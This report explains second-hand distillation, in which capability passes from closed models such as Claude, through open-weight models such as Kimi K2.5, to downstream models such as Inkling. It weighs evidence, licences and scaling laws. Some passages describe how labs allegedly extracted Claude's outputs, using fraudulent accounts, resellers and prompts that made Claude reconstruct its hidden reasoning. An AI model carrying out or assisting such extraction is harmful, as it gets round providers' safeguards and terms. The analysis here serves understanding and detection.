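# Second-hand distillation: capability passed from closed AI models through open-weight models

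## What second-hand distillation is

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it because it is cheap. A large model's skills take a great deal of data and computing to produce, but a student can learn many of them from samples of the model's outputs. AI companies routinely distil their own models to get smaller versions that cost less to run.

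Second-hand distillation adds a second stage to ordinary distillation. First, an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, learns from a closed model, which its owner offers only through its own service. Other developers then train their own models on the open-weight model's outputs, or modify the open-weight model itself. They may gain some of the closed model's capability without accepting its owner's terms.

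### The forms distillation takes

A language model writes by giving a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, picking one, and repeating. The most direct form of distillation copies those probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher might put 0.92 on "Canberra", 0.05 on "Sydney" and spread the rest thinly over 100,000 other tokens. Write $p(v)$ for the teacher's probability for token $v$ and $q(v)$ for the student's. Training then adjusts the student to lower

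$$-\sum_v p(v)\log q(v)$$

at each position in the text. The sum is smallest when $q$ equals $p$, so the student learns the right answer and also learns that Sydney is the plausible mistake. In a variant called on-policy distillation the student writes the text itself and the teacher's probabilities serve to score each token it chose. Other variants match the teacher's hidden states, the intermediate numbers inside the network.

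All of this requires numbers that a closed service mostly withholds. The service returns text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens. Someone who has the teacher's weights can compute the probability of every token. Differences between the two models' vocabularies used to be an obstacle, but Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), a post from the main site for sharing open models, recommends a method called GOLD that matches probabilities across different vocabularies.

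The second form needs only text. The developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts, saves the answers, and trains the student to predict them token by token. At each position the penalty is $-\log q(y)$, where $y$ is the token the teacher wrote. Averaged over many samples, this penalty comes to the same sum as before, so written answers carry the same signal but with more noise, and they require more queries.

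The most useful text to collect is the reasoning trace, the written working a model produces before its answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, reports in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that owners of closed models typically obscure this trace. Distillers work to extract it, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes one workaround in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It says the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and had it write out the reasoning that might have led to them. This reconstruction may differ from Claude's original working, but it is still usable as training data.

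In the third form, the teacher is a judge or a data generator. The student writes an answer, the teacher grades it, and the grade becomes the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes well-rewarded outputs more likely. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek also used Claude in this way, with scoring rubrics. A teacher can also write exercises, choose the better of two answers, or clean up documents. This form, too, needs only the teacher's text output. A grade carries far less information than a page of working, and a student trained only on grades may never receive any of the teacher's own solutions.

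It is debatable how broadly the word "distillation" should apply. *The distillation panic*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, includes the data-generator role and gives a hard case. A developer uses a GPT model to make training data for a small model that converts PDFs to clean text, runs the small model over a large set of documents, and trains a new model from scratch on the result. Under the definition above, the small model is certainly distilled from GPT, and the new model descends from GPT at second hand. But the new model probably got little from GPT beyond cleaner documents. It is much easier to establish that a model is in the chain than that it gained something from it.

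### Authorised and unauthorised distillation

Distillation can be permitted or forbidden depending on whose model is the teacher. The Frontier Model Forum calls it authorised when it happens inside one company or when an open model's permissive licence allows it, and adversarial when outsiders use covert or indirect access, often in breach of the developer's terms. Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" in the same post that accuses three laboratories of distilling Claude through fraudulent accounts.

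Interconnects objects to the phrase "distillation attack", arguing that the jailbreaks and false identities are the wrongdoing and that the label will discredit an ordinary practice. The essay considers even plain distillation through a paid account a grey area, because the terms for Claude and GPT generally forbid using the service to build competing language models but the owners have rarely enforced those terms. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled from OpenAI.

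The objection about vocabulary is fair, but it doesn't change the contractual point that distillation is unauthorised if the teacher's owner has forbidden it, even when the developer uses an honest account and a real name. Permission applies separately to each step, meaning one act of training from a teacher to a student, so one chain can contain a forbidden step followed by an authorised one.

### A chain of three models

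A, the source model, is the closed model at the start of the chain. B, the intermediary, is an open-weight model that learned from A or is said to have. C, the downstream model, is made from B.

"Open weights" means only that the model's parameters can be downloaded. The training data and code often stay private. Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, released its Kimi K2.5 model with downloadable weights in January 2026, but the European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* entry lists no weights for the underlying base model and notes that the public repository contains no code. So having B's weights does not reveal which model it was distilled from. The licence determines what people may do with the weights. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows nearly any use, including further training.

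C's developer can build it from B in two ways. The first is to run B, collect its outputs and train a separate model on them. C can then have any size and design, and it receives only what appears in the outputs the developer chose to collect. The second is to train B's weights further, which is fine-tuning in the broad sense. C then starts with everything B had, including abilities and habits nobody asked for, and loses only what the later training removes.

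The software company Cursor took the second route with its coding model, Composer 2. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the team compared candidate base models on coding knowledge and similar measures and chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters. The team then continued training it on mostly code and applied reinforcement learning on software tasks. Cursor did not mention K2.5 when it launched Composer 2. The connection became public after Moonshot employees examined the model, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026).

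C's developer can also get more information from B than B's developer could get from A. B's developer had only A's text outputs, with its reasoning hidden, and risked being banned. C's developer can read B's full reasoning traces, compute all its output probabilities and query it without limit. This makes B easier to distill than A, but it doesn't recover anything that B failed to learn from A.

### A worked case: Claude, Kimi K2.5 and Inkling

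Thinking Machines Lab, the American company led by Mira Murati, released a model called Inkling on 15 July 2026. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists its licence as Apache 2.0. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for any one token. The company pre-trained it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, without starting from anyone else's weights. Pre-training is the long first phase in which a model learns to predict raw data. Post-training then teaches it to answer questions and carry out tasks.

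Thinking Machines Lab says in its launch announcement that it began post-training by fine-tuning Inkling on synthetic data from a group of open-weight models, "including Kimi K2.5". This is the second form of distillation above, training on the teacher's written answers. The company says this step used a small fraction of the compute and that most went into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks. Axios reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) that the company built Inkling from scratch and that it used data from Kimi K2.5. These statements are compatible because "from scratch" describes where the weights began, not what the model later learned from.

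The evidence for the link from B to C is about as strong as the evidence for such links gets, because the developer disclosed it voluntarily. But the announcement doesn't give the number of examples or their subjects, and the word "including" implies that there were other, unnamed teachers, which may themselves have been trained on other models' outputs. The company's model card and its general *Training Data Documentation* mention synthetic data but don't name any teacher.

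The link from A to B is an allegation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot of drawing more than 3.4 million exchanges from Claude. Anthropic referred only to "Kimi models", without naming K2.5, and gave no dates for the traffic. K2.5 was already out by then, so even if the accusation is correct, the data could have gone into K2.5, a later model, or experiments that Moonshot never released.

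The chain now also extends from Inkling to a smaller model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) describes how the company trained an early version of this model partly by on-policy distillation, with Inkling as the teacher, and then gave it two more weeks of reinforcement learning on coding.

| Link | Route | Standing | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude to Kimi models in general | Outputs | Alleged | Anthropic |
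| Claude to Kimi K2.5 in particular | Outputs | Not shown | Anthropic does not name K2.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 to Inkling | Outputs | Documented | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Inkling to Inkling-Small | Outputs, scored by the teacher's probabilities | Documented | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2 | Weights | Documented | *Composer 2 Technical Report* |

Inkling learned from a model whose maker has been accused of distilling Claude. The evidence is far from enough to say that Inkling was distilled from Claude.

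Benchmark scores do not show how much a student model's initial distillation mattered, because heavy reinforcement learning afterwards can leave it below, level with or above its teacher. In Thinking Machines Lab's published results, Inkling and K2.5 score almost the same without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge (29.7% and 29.4%). K2.5 leads by four points when tools are allowed, while Inkling leads by more than twelve on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line.

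### Why C may do with B what it may not do with A

If Thinking Machines had generated the same starter data with Claude, it would have needed access to Anthropic's service, whose terms restrict building competing models. With K2.5, it needed only the weights or a host that runs them, and the relevant permission is Moonshot's.

A customer can be banned for building a rival product on A's outputs, but Moonshot freely permits building one with B's weights. Its modified MIT licence for the earlier K2 model grants the right to use, modify and sell, and ScanCode LicenseDB classes it as permissive in its entry *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*. The software developer Simon Willison explains in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) that the licence's one addition is a requirement for very large commercial products to display the name "Kimi K2". K2.5 also carries a modified MIT licence. When Cursor's Composer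 2 turned out to be built on K2.5, Moonshot publicly congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Moonshot called this "the open model ecosystem we love to support" and noted that Cursor had access through a commercial partnership with a hosting company.

Under the legal rule of privity, a contract binds only its parties, so if Moonshot broke Anthropic's terms, the breach is Moonshot's. The Frontier Model Forum's definition counts training on a permissively licensed open model as authorised distillation, and it makes no exception for models that were themselves trained in breach of another company's terms. Inkling's Apache licence then gives other developers a similar freedom to train on Inkling.

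A licence from Moonshot covers only Moonshot's own objections and cannot waive any non-contractual claim Anthropic may have. C's developer may also be a customer of A, in which case A's terms directly govern what it does with that account. Thinking Machines ran Claude Fable 5 on a chart-reading test for the Inkling launch, so it evidently had some form of access to Claude. Running a test is not distillation, but a company in that position cannot claim to be outside A's terms merely because its training data came from B.

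Anyone judging a chain like this needs to ask which of A's abilities reached B, and how much of that survived the step to C. They also need to ask which contracts, licences, laws or technical measures still apply to the people holding C, who may never have dealt with A. These are separate questions, because a great deal of capability may have passed to people who have no obligations to A's owner, and a developer may be bound by strict terms even though its model gained almost nothing from A.

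## Checking whether the open model learned from a closed one

The link from A to B is usually the hardest in a chain to establish. B's developer knows what went into the training data but has a strong reason not to disclose it if A's terms forbade it. A's owner can see the prompts A received and the answers it gave, but not what anyone did with those answers afterwards. Everyone else has to rely on B's behaviour and whatever companies and governments choose to publish.

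One claim is that people working for B's developer gathered A's outputs in bulk (the collection claim). A separate claim is that those outputs were used to train a particular released model (the training claim). Most of the published evidence bears on the collection claim, but a lot of commentary treats it as if it also settled the training claim.

### What a provider's logs can show

The most detailed public report from a provider is the one Anthropic published in February 2026. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts it considered fraudulent. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to the Chinese lab MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

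That averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, which isn't much for someone who writes code with Claude all day, so a single account may look ordinary. Anthropic instead looked for coordination, such as near-identical prompts arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. It used IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure to identify who was behind the traffic. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic says the metadata on Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

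If Anthropic has described all this accurately, it is good evidence of collection. Outsiders can't check the account, because Anthropic published its conclusions and one approximated prompt but not the logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it used the same report to argue for controls on chip exports.

The count of 3.4 million exchanges could be too high or too low as a measure of what Moonshot got. An exchange might be a one-line grade or a long piece of code, and Anthropic gives no figure for tokens. The laboratories may have thrown many of the answers away or used them only for evaluation. The count may also include other people's traffic, because the laboratories used resellers, and Anthropic says at least one reseller mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. But the count leaves out anything Anthropic failed to detect, and any Claude answers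 that a laboratory bought from someone who had saved them.

The MiniMax case is the closest Anthropic comes to showing that a lab trained a model on Claude's outputs. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and the timing matched MiniMax's public product roadmap. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Comparing products could also explain the quick switch, but probably not the campaign's 13 million exchanges. Anthropic still inferred the training from the traffic, and it did not name the model.

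### What developers write down

A paper or patent can establish both that a developer collected a closed model's outputs and that it trained a model on them, because its authors may name the teacher, the student and the size of the dataset. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, and AsiaOne published the results in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

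The clearest example is a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which reports the distillation directly, so it doesn't have to be inferred. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. By comparison, the smallest of the three totals Anthropic reported, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, is about thirty times the number of o1 answers the researchers selected.

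Alibaba's own researchers described a larger pipeline in April 2025. They used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored the responses, and trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan reported using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents. These plans helped train a smaller model to organise such work.

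The student models in these papers may not be the models people download. The university's further-trained copy of Qwen2.5-72B is a different model from the one Alibaba published, and Alibaba's researchers may have trained experimental models that never contributed to a release. A paper that names GPT-4o as the teacher doesn't necessarily show a breach, since OpenAI's restriction on training competing models has exceptions. A company that wanted to hide its teacher wouldn't write a paper about it, so the absence of such a paper is very weak evidence that the company didn't use a closed model.

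### Government accusations and the replies

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, across millions of interactions since at least late 2024. In an April memo, the White House had already accused China-based actors of "industrial-scale" distillation (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

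The advisory is useful because it gives details about each company, which The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports. The agencies allege that Moonshot began drawing on Claude and GPT in mid-2025 and collected millions of exchanges to use for the Kimi models. Anthropic's report lacks these dates. If collection began in mid-2025, Moonshot would have had about six months to use the data before it released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026.

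It is unclear how much independent evidence the advisory adds. The agencies may have relied on logs from Anthropic and OpenAI, in which case much of the evidence is the same, but they may also have intelligence of their own. For the claim about DeepSeek, there is at least an earlier, similar observation from a different provider. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's service in 2024.

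The agencies went further and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. That claim depends on how much the copied data helped, which an access log can't show. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

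None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, The Next Web reports. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The embassy had called the claims in the April memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Alibaba, Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University did not respond to Reuters about their papers.

In private, Chinese officials seem to have taken a position that is hard to reconcile with the public denials. A US official told Reuters that, at a meeting in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. However, this account comes from the US side.

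Testimony from an American competitor supports the "standard technique" defence. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models, as Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) recounts. TechRound quotes him as saying, "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies," and later, "It is standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI." The second remark is milder, since checking one model against another needn't involve training.

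Musk's admission is strong evidence that xAI distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, because he made it under oath about his own company. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the industry, because he had an obvious interest in making xAI's conduct look normal. Still, it should raise the initial estimate of how likely any laboratory, including an American one, is to have done the same.

### When a model gives the wrong name

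In January 2026, a month before Anthropic's report, users noticed that Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Its successor, Kimi K3, did the same in July. The most repeated figure, about 15%, comes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who found that 7 of the 48 answers to his probes named Claude.

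*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, by a different team from the MATS training programme, reports 4 in 10 on 17 July with no other instructions to the model. With only ten samples, the 95% range runs from about 17% to 69%, so the two results don't really conflict. The MATS team got none in 40 when it tried the same service again on 20 July, and it suspects a fix on the server side. Repeating the test on downloaded weights would rule out such changes between runs.

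An open model may claim to be a closed one simply because the web text it was trained on is full of other models' output. It learns from that text how AI assistants talk and what they call themselves, and it may use a famous name unless later training firmly teaches it its own. Ziqian Zhong tested this in *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred* with OLMo 3, an open model with a searchable training corpus that mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times. Before any training as an assistant, the 32-billion-parameter version already identified as GPT in 25.6% of its answers to identity questions. Zhong then trained it on 1,000 answers written by people, and the figure rose to 45.5%, because the training made it more like an assistant and ChatGPT was the assistant it had learned most about.

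A model that calls itself by another model's name was not necessarily distilled from that model. In *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a survey of 102 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT on one Chinese prompt and DeepSeek on another. *Who do LLMs self-identify as* surveyed 190 models, excluding services that add hidden instructions to the user's question, and found that about 60% gave a wrong name at least once.

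But the typical model in that survey did so in under 1% of its answers, and the Kimi models are not typical. When Kimi K2 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95 to 100% of the time. A model that is merely confused gives many different names. Perceptron Mk1, for example, gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers but spread them over more than a dozen identities. In the earlier survey, K2.5 identified as another model in 39% of calls, counting its reasoning traces as well as its answers. A high rate of misidentification with one consistent name is harder to attribute to general web text, particularly because ChatGPT is much more common there than Claude.

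In Zhong's other runs, real distillation did lead the model to identify as its teacher. Zhong had Claude Sonnet 4 answer the same everyday questions, removed every example that mentioned a model or laboratory, and trained OLMo on the rest. OLMo then identified as Claude 52.8% of the time, compared with 2.8% after training on the human-written answers. Deleting the teacher's name from the data therefore may not hide the teacher. Because 1,000 answers were enough to produce this effect, a wrong name can't show how much of the teacher's output a model was trained on.

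Zhong found that the effect depended mostly on style. Rewriting the Claude answers in caveman English removed nearly all of it in two of three models. This meant a student might name whichever model its data sounded like, even if a different model had written it. In a follow-up, *Models inherit the writer, not who the writer was imitating*, researchers had GPT, Claude and Gemini imitate one another and trained students on the results in 36 combinations. The students picked up the imitated style, but their claims to be the imitated model rose by only 0.3 percentage points. Claims to be the model that had written the text stayed 17.7 points above the control.

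A model giving the wrong name for itself is some evidence of who wrote its training text, but it doesn't show how the text got there. Claude's answers could have come from a public web page or from a fraudulent account. K3 could even have picked up the name from K2.5's outputs, without any new text from Claude, which would be second-hand distillation inside one company.

Two results from Greenblatt's probes suggest that K3 had more direct contact with Claude. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that his comparison models, a Qwen and a GPT, never claimed to be Claude in 48 samples each. When Greenblatt supplied the start of K3's reply, K3 completed it with dated version labels that developers use to call Claude through its programming interface. Claude models don't refer to themselves by these labels, which suggests that K3 learned from records of such calls. However,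 the labels also appear in public code and documentation, and most of K3's claims to be Claude came from one phrasing of the question.

K3's writing style doesn't match the name especially well. In tests that offered the model a reward for lying, the MATS team found phrases like "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses and 11% of K3's. K3 used em-dashes in 95% of its responses, close to GPT-5.2's 92%, while Sonnet used none. The team picked these markers by hand and did not regard its results as proof of distillation.

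Some people try to identify a model's teacher from the student's weaknesses. Zvi Mowshowitz discusses one such argument in *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents*. A tester found K3 strangely weak at computer security, which would make sense if it had learned from Claude Fable, a model that refuses such tasks. But Fable also refused most of a computational biology benchmark on which K3 beat Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, so the argument doesn't hold for biology. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3 but comes nowhere near explaining all of it. Statistical attribution tests are better evidence than a model's weaknesses or the name it gives itself, because they compare far more of its output with that of candidate teachers.

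### Grading the link

A piece of evidence counts for as much as it is likelier under one story than the other. If $L$ is the claim that B learned from A and $E$ is the evidence, then

$$\frac{P(L\mid E)}{P(\text{not }L\mid E)}=\frac{P(L)}{P(\text{not }L)}\times\frac{P(E\mid L)}{P(E\mid \text{not }L)}$$

Suppose someone starts at even odds that a model learned from Claude's outputs, and thinks a model that did is three times as likely to persistently give the wrong name for itself as one that didn't. If the model does this, the odds become three to one, or 75%. The figure of three is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. Further evidence multiplies the odds again only if it is independent. Multiplying once for Anthropic's report and again for an advisory based on Anthropic's logs would count the same evidence twice.

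In practice a rough scale is more honest than a number:

| Grade | Evidence available | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Documented | B's developer names A as the teacher and B as the student | Collection and training |
| Corroborated | A provider or government ties collection to B's developer at the right time, and separate tests of B point to the same teacher | Collection, and probably training |
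| Alleged | A provider or government accuses the developer, with no evidence about B itself | Collection |
| Suggestive | Only B's behaviour points to A | B saw some of A's text, from whatever source |
| Unsupported | Distillation is common in the industry | Nothing about B in particular |

Shanghai Jiao Tong's version of Qwen2.5-72B is graded as a documented case of distillation from o1 because the researchers named both models and reported the number of training examples. The grade doesn't apply to the Qwen2.5-72B that Alibaba released.

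The claim that Kimi K2.5 learned from Claude is rated "corroborated". Anthropic's report alone would leave it at "alleged", but the advisory adds a date that fits, and users had noticed K2.5 calling itself Claude before Anthropic accused anyone, which is separate evidence. However, Kimi K2 also calls itself Claude, and Moonshot released it in July 2025, at about the time the agencies say the collection began. Some Claude text may therefore have reached the Kimi models earlier or by another route. In the chain that continues to Inkling, K2.5 more likely than not learned something from Claude's outputs, but none of this evidence indicates how much.

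## Estimating how much capability passes at each step

The capability that passes in one step is the difference between what the student can do and what it could have done without that teacher. Researchers can measure it by training the same student twice, with and without the teacher's data. For a commercial model such as Kimi K2.5, only the developer could run that comparison. Outsiders have to rely on theory, smaller experiments and whatever the developer discloses.

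### The distillation scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how well a model will perform from its size and its data. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, fitted one for distillation, using students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens of text. They measured cross-entropy, which is the penalty $-\log q(y)$ averaged over a sample of ordinary text. Lower is better. Their law is

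$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde L_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{a}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{b}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $L_S$ | The student's cross-entropy after distillation |
| $L_T$ | The teacher's cross-entropy |
| $\tilde L_S$ | The cross-entropy the same student would have reached on the same number of tokens with no teacher |
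| $N_S$ | The student's parameters, leaving out those that only encode its vocabulary |
| $D_S$ | The number of tokens the student learns from |
| $d_1$ | The ratio of $L_T$ to $\tilde L_S$ at which the teacher's effect changes |
| $c_0, c_1, f_1$ | Positive constants for how strongly and how abruptly that effect changes |
| $a, b, \alpha', \beta', \gamma'$ | Positive constants for how fast imitation improves with size and data |

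The first term is the teacher's own loss, and everything after it is the student's error in imitating the teacher. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets bigger or is trained on more tokens, so an enormous student with unlimited data would match its teacher. The factors before it grow as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. Past some point, improving the teacher raises the imitation error by more than it lowers the teacher's loss, so a stronger teacher produces a worse student, an effect called the capacity gap.

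The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through $L_T$. If that holds along a chain, C's developer should care how good B is and not how B became good. Writing $e$ for the imitation error at each step, $L_B = L_A + e_B$ and $L_C = L_B + e_C$, so

$$L_C = L_A + e_B + e_C$$

The errors add up, but $e_C$ is smaller than it would be if C imitated A directly, because B is easier to imitate. If A is far too strong for C, C can do better by learning from B than from A. The review *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which each stage of a chain is an easier problem but its errors can carry over into the next.

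The law fits its own data to within about 1%, but applying it to chains like the one from Claude to Inkling requires care. Busbridge and colleagues studied pre-training, with students that saw the teacher's full probabilities and teachers that had learned from ordinary text. Most of the distillation in this report happens in post-training, on written answers. Because all its constants are positive, the formula also never predicts that a student will beat its teacher, although some students in the experiments did. With enough tokens or compute, a student that learned from ordinary text always caught up with the distilled one, so in this setting a teacher saves data and compute but doesn't raise the student's eventual limit.

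### When a weaker teacher is the better one

*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) distilled teachers of three sizes, each trained on 300 billion tokens, into a 1.7-billion-parameter student. The student's accuracy on later tests improved by 4.3% with a teacher of its own size, 3.5% with the 3.8-billion-parameter teacher and 2.8% with the 8-billion-parameter teacher.

The same thing happens with reasoning traces. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project to find good training data for reasoning models, compared the open models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 as teachers. R1 is the stronger model, scoring 23% higher on one set of engineering entrance exam questions, but QwQ's students did better by 1.9% on code and 2.6% on mathematics. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) tested many teacher-student pairs and found that neither the teacher's size nor its scores reliably predicted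 the student's gain. Teachers from unfamiliar model families often did worse, perhaps because their style of reasoning was harder to learn.

How much the gap matters depends on the stage of training and on how much the candidate teachers differ in capability. The French company Mistral reports in *Ministral 3* (2026) that its smaller teacher worked better in pre-training and its more capable one worked better in post-training. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that students usually benefited from a much better teacher despite the gap. So if B is only slightly weaker than A, it may teach a small C just as well or better, but if B learned little from A, being easier to imitate probably won't make up for that.

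### A two-step example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that B and C both start from base models that score 40 on some test, that A scores 80, and that each step passes on 70% of the gap between the teacher and the student's base. Then

$$B = 40 + 0.7\times(80-40) = 68$$

$$C = 40 + 0.7\times(68-40) = 59.6$$

C keeps 49% of A's lead over the base, since $0.7\times0.7=0.49$. A third step would leave a model at 53.7. Real developers rarely follow this simple recipe, and small changes to it alter both the score and how one should read it:

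| Change | Calculation | C's score |
|---|---|---|
| C starts from a base that scores 55 | $55+0.7\times(68-55)$ | 64.1 |
| C adds reinforcement learning worth 15 points | $59.6+15$ | 74.6 |
| C learns equally from B and an unrelated teacher that scores 72 | $40+0.7\times(70-40)$ | 61 |

With the stronger base, C's final score is higher, but it gains only 9.1 points from B, compared with 19.6 before. Someone who looked only at the final scores would wrongly conclude that more capability had passed from B to C.

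With reinforcement learning, C overtakes B. Distillation's contribution then depends on what the base model would have scored with the same reinforcement learning but no distillation. Distillation added 19.6 points if that score is 55, and 4.6 points if it is 70. If it is 74.6, distillation only saved time and money.

In the case with two teachers, half of C's examples came from B. But C would have scored 62.4 by learning from the other teacher alone, so including B's examples slightly lowered its score. Real teachers have different strengths, and a mixture can beat any one of them, but a teacher's share of the examples is still a poor guide to what it contributed.

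The example also assumes that B's whole 28-point lead over its base came from A. If A's outputs supplied only 7 of those points and B's developer produced the rest, then only 4.9 of C's 19.6 points trace back to A. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how many points of Kimi K2.5's lead over its base came from closed models' outputs.

### What experiments have measured

The assumption of a fixed 70% is easy to check against real students. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned six open Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples made with R1, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. It used no reinforcement learning on these students, so their gains came from the samples. To estimate how much of the gap to R1 the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student closed, we can use the chat-tuned version of the same Qwen model as an approximate starting point. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that version's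 scores in *s1*.

| Test | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | R1's student | R1 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 26.7 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 86% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 84.0 | 94.3 | 97.3 | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 49.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 | 58% |

The share passed on varies a lot between tests, and it was lowest on the test that depends most on factual knowledge. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, was similarly uneven. It scored 28.9 on AIME, against 9.3 for GPT-4o, but only 33.8 on GPQA, against 49.9 for GPT-4o. The student's prior knowledge also mattered. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student scored 70.0 on AIME, below a Qwen student less than half its size.

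DeepSeek also ran something close to the missing comparison. It gave the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning with no teacher, and that model scored 47.0 on AIME and 55.0 on GPQA. The distilled student scored 25.6 points higher on AIME and 7.1 points higher on GPQA. So at that size, and with that much reinforcement learning, the student could not have reached its scores without a teacher, though a larger run might have narrowed the difference.

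Muennighoff and colleagues compared a closed teacher with an open one. They picked 1,000 hard and varied questions, collected reasoning traces and answers from Google's closed Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them in 26 minutes on 16 processors. A week after publishing the result, they regenerated the traces with the open-weight R1 and repeated the fine-tuning.

| Test | Before | Gemini traces | R1 traces |
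|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2025 | not given | 26.7 | 50.0 |
| MATH-500 | 84.0 | 92.6 | 94.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 56.6 | 60.6 |

The open teacher, R1, gave better results on every test. An AIME exam set has only 30 problems, so its lead was two problems in 2024 and seven in 2025. The team also tried Claude 3.7 as the teacher and got worse results than with R1, but didn't publish the scores. A developer with free access to R1 would have gained nothing on this task by breaking Google's or Anthropic's terms. But Gemini and R1 are separate teachers, so these results don't show how an intermediary compares with its own source.

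Gemini scored 60 on AIME 2024, so its student closed 70% of the gap, which happens to match the invented figure above. R1's student closed only 56% but ended up with a higher score because the gap was larger. The pass rate therefore isn't a fixed property of the student. It also varies between measurements. A later table by Muennighoff and colleagues lists DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student at 58.3 on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek reports 72.6. Using the lower score reduces the share in the first table from 86% to 60%.

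All these figures are based on test scores, which can miss other losses. Wang (2026) argues in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* that a student may match its teacher's score and still be less well calibrated, less resistant to odd inputs or less able to recover from its own mistakes. Wang cites tests of distilled code models in which performance under adversarial attack fell by up to 285% more than the teacher's. A 70% pass rate on a benchmark may therefore overstate how much of the teacher's capability for real work the student gained.

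Experiments with two or more steps are rarer and mostly use small models. *MiCoTA* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on traces from two 32-billion-parameter teachers, then used it to teach smaller students. The students did better with the intermediary's traces than with the larger teachers' traces, as the capacity gap would predict. But they still did worse than before any of this training, so the pass rate was negative even with the intermediary.

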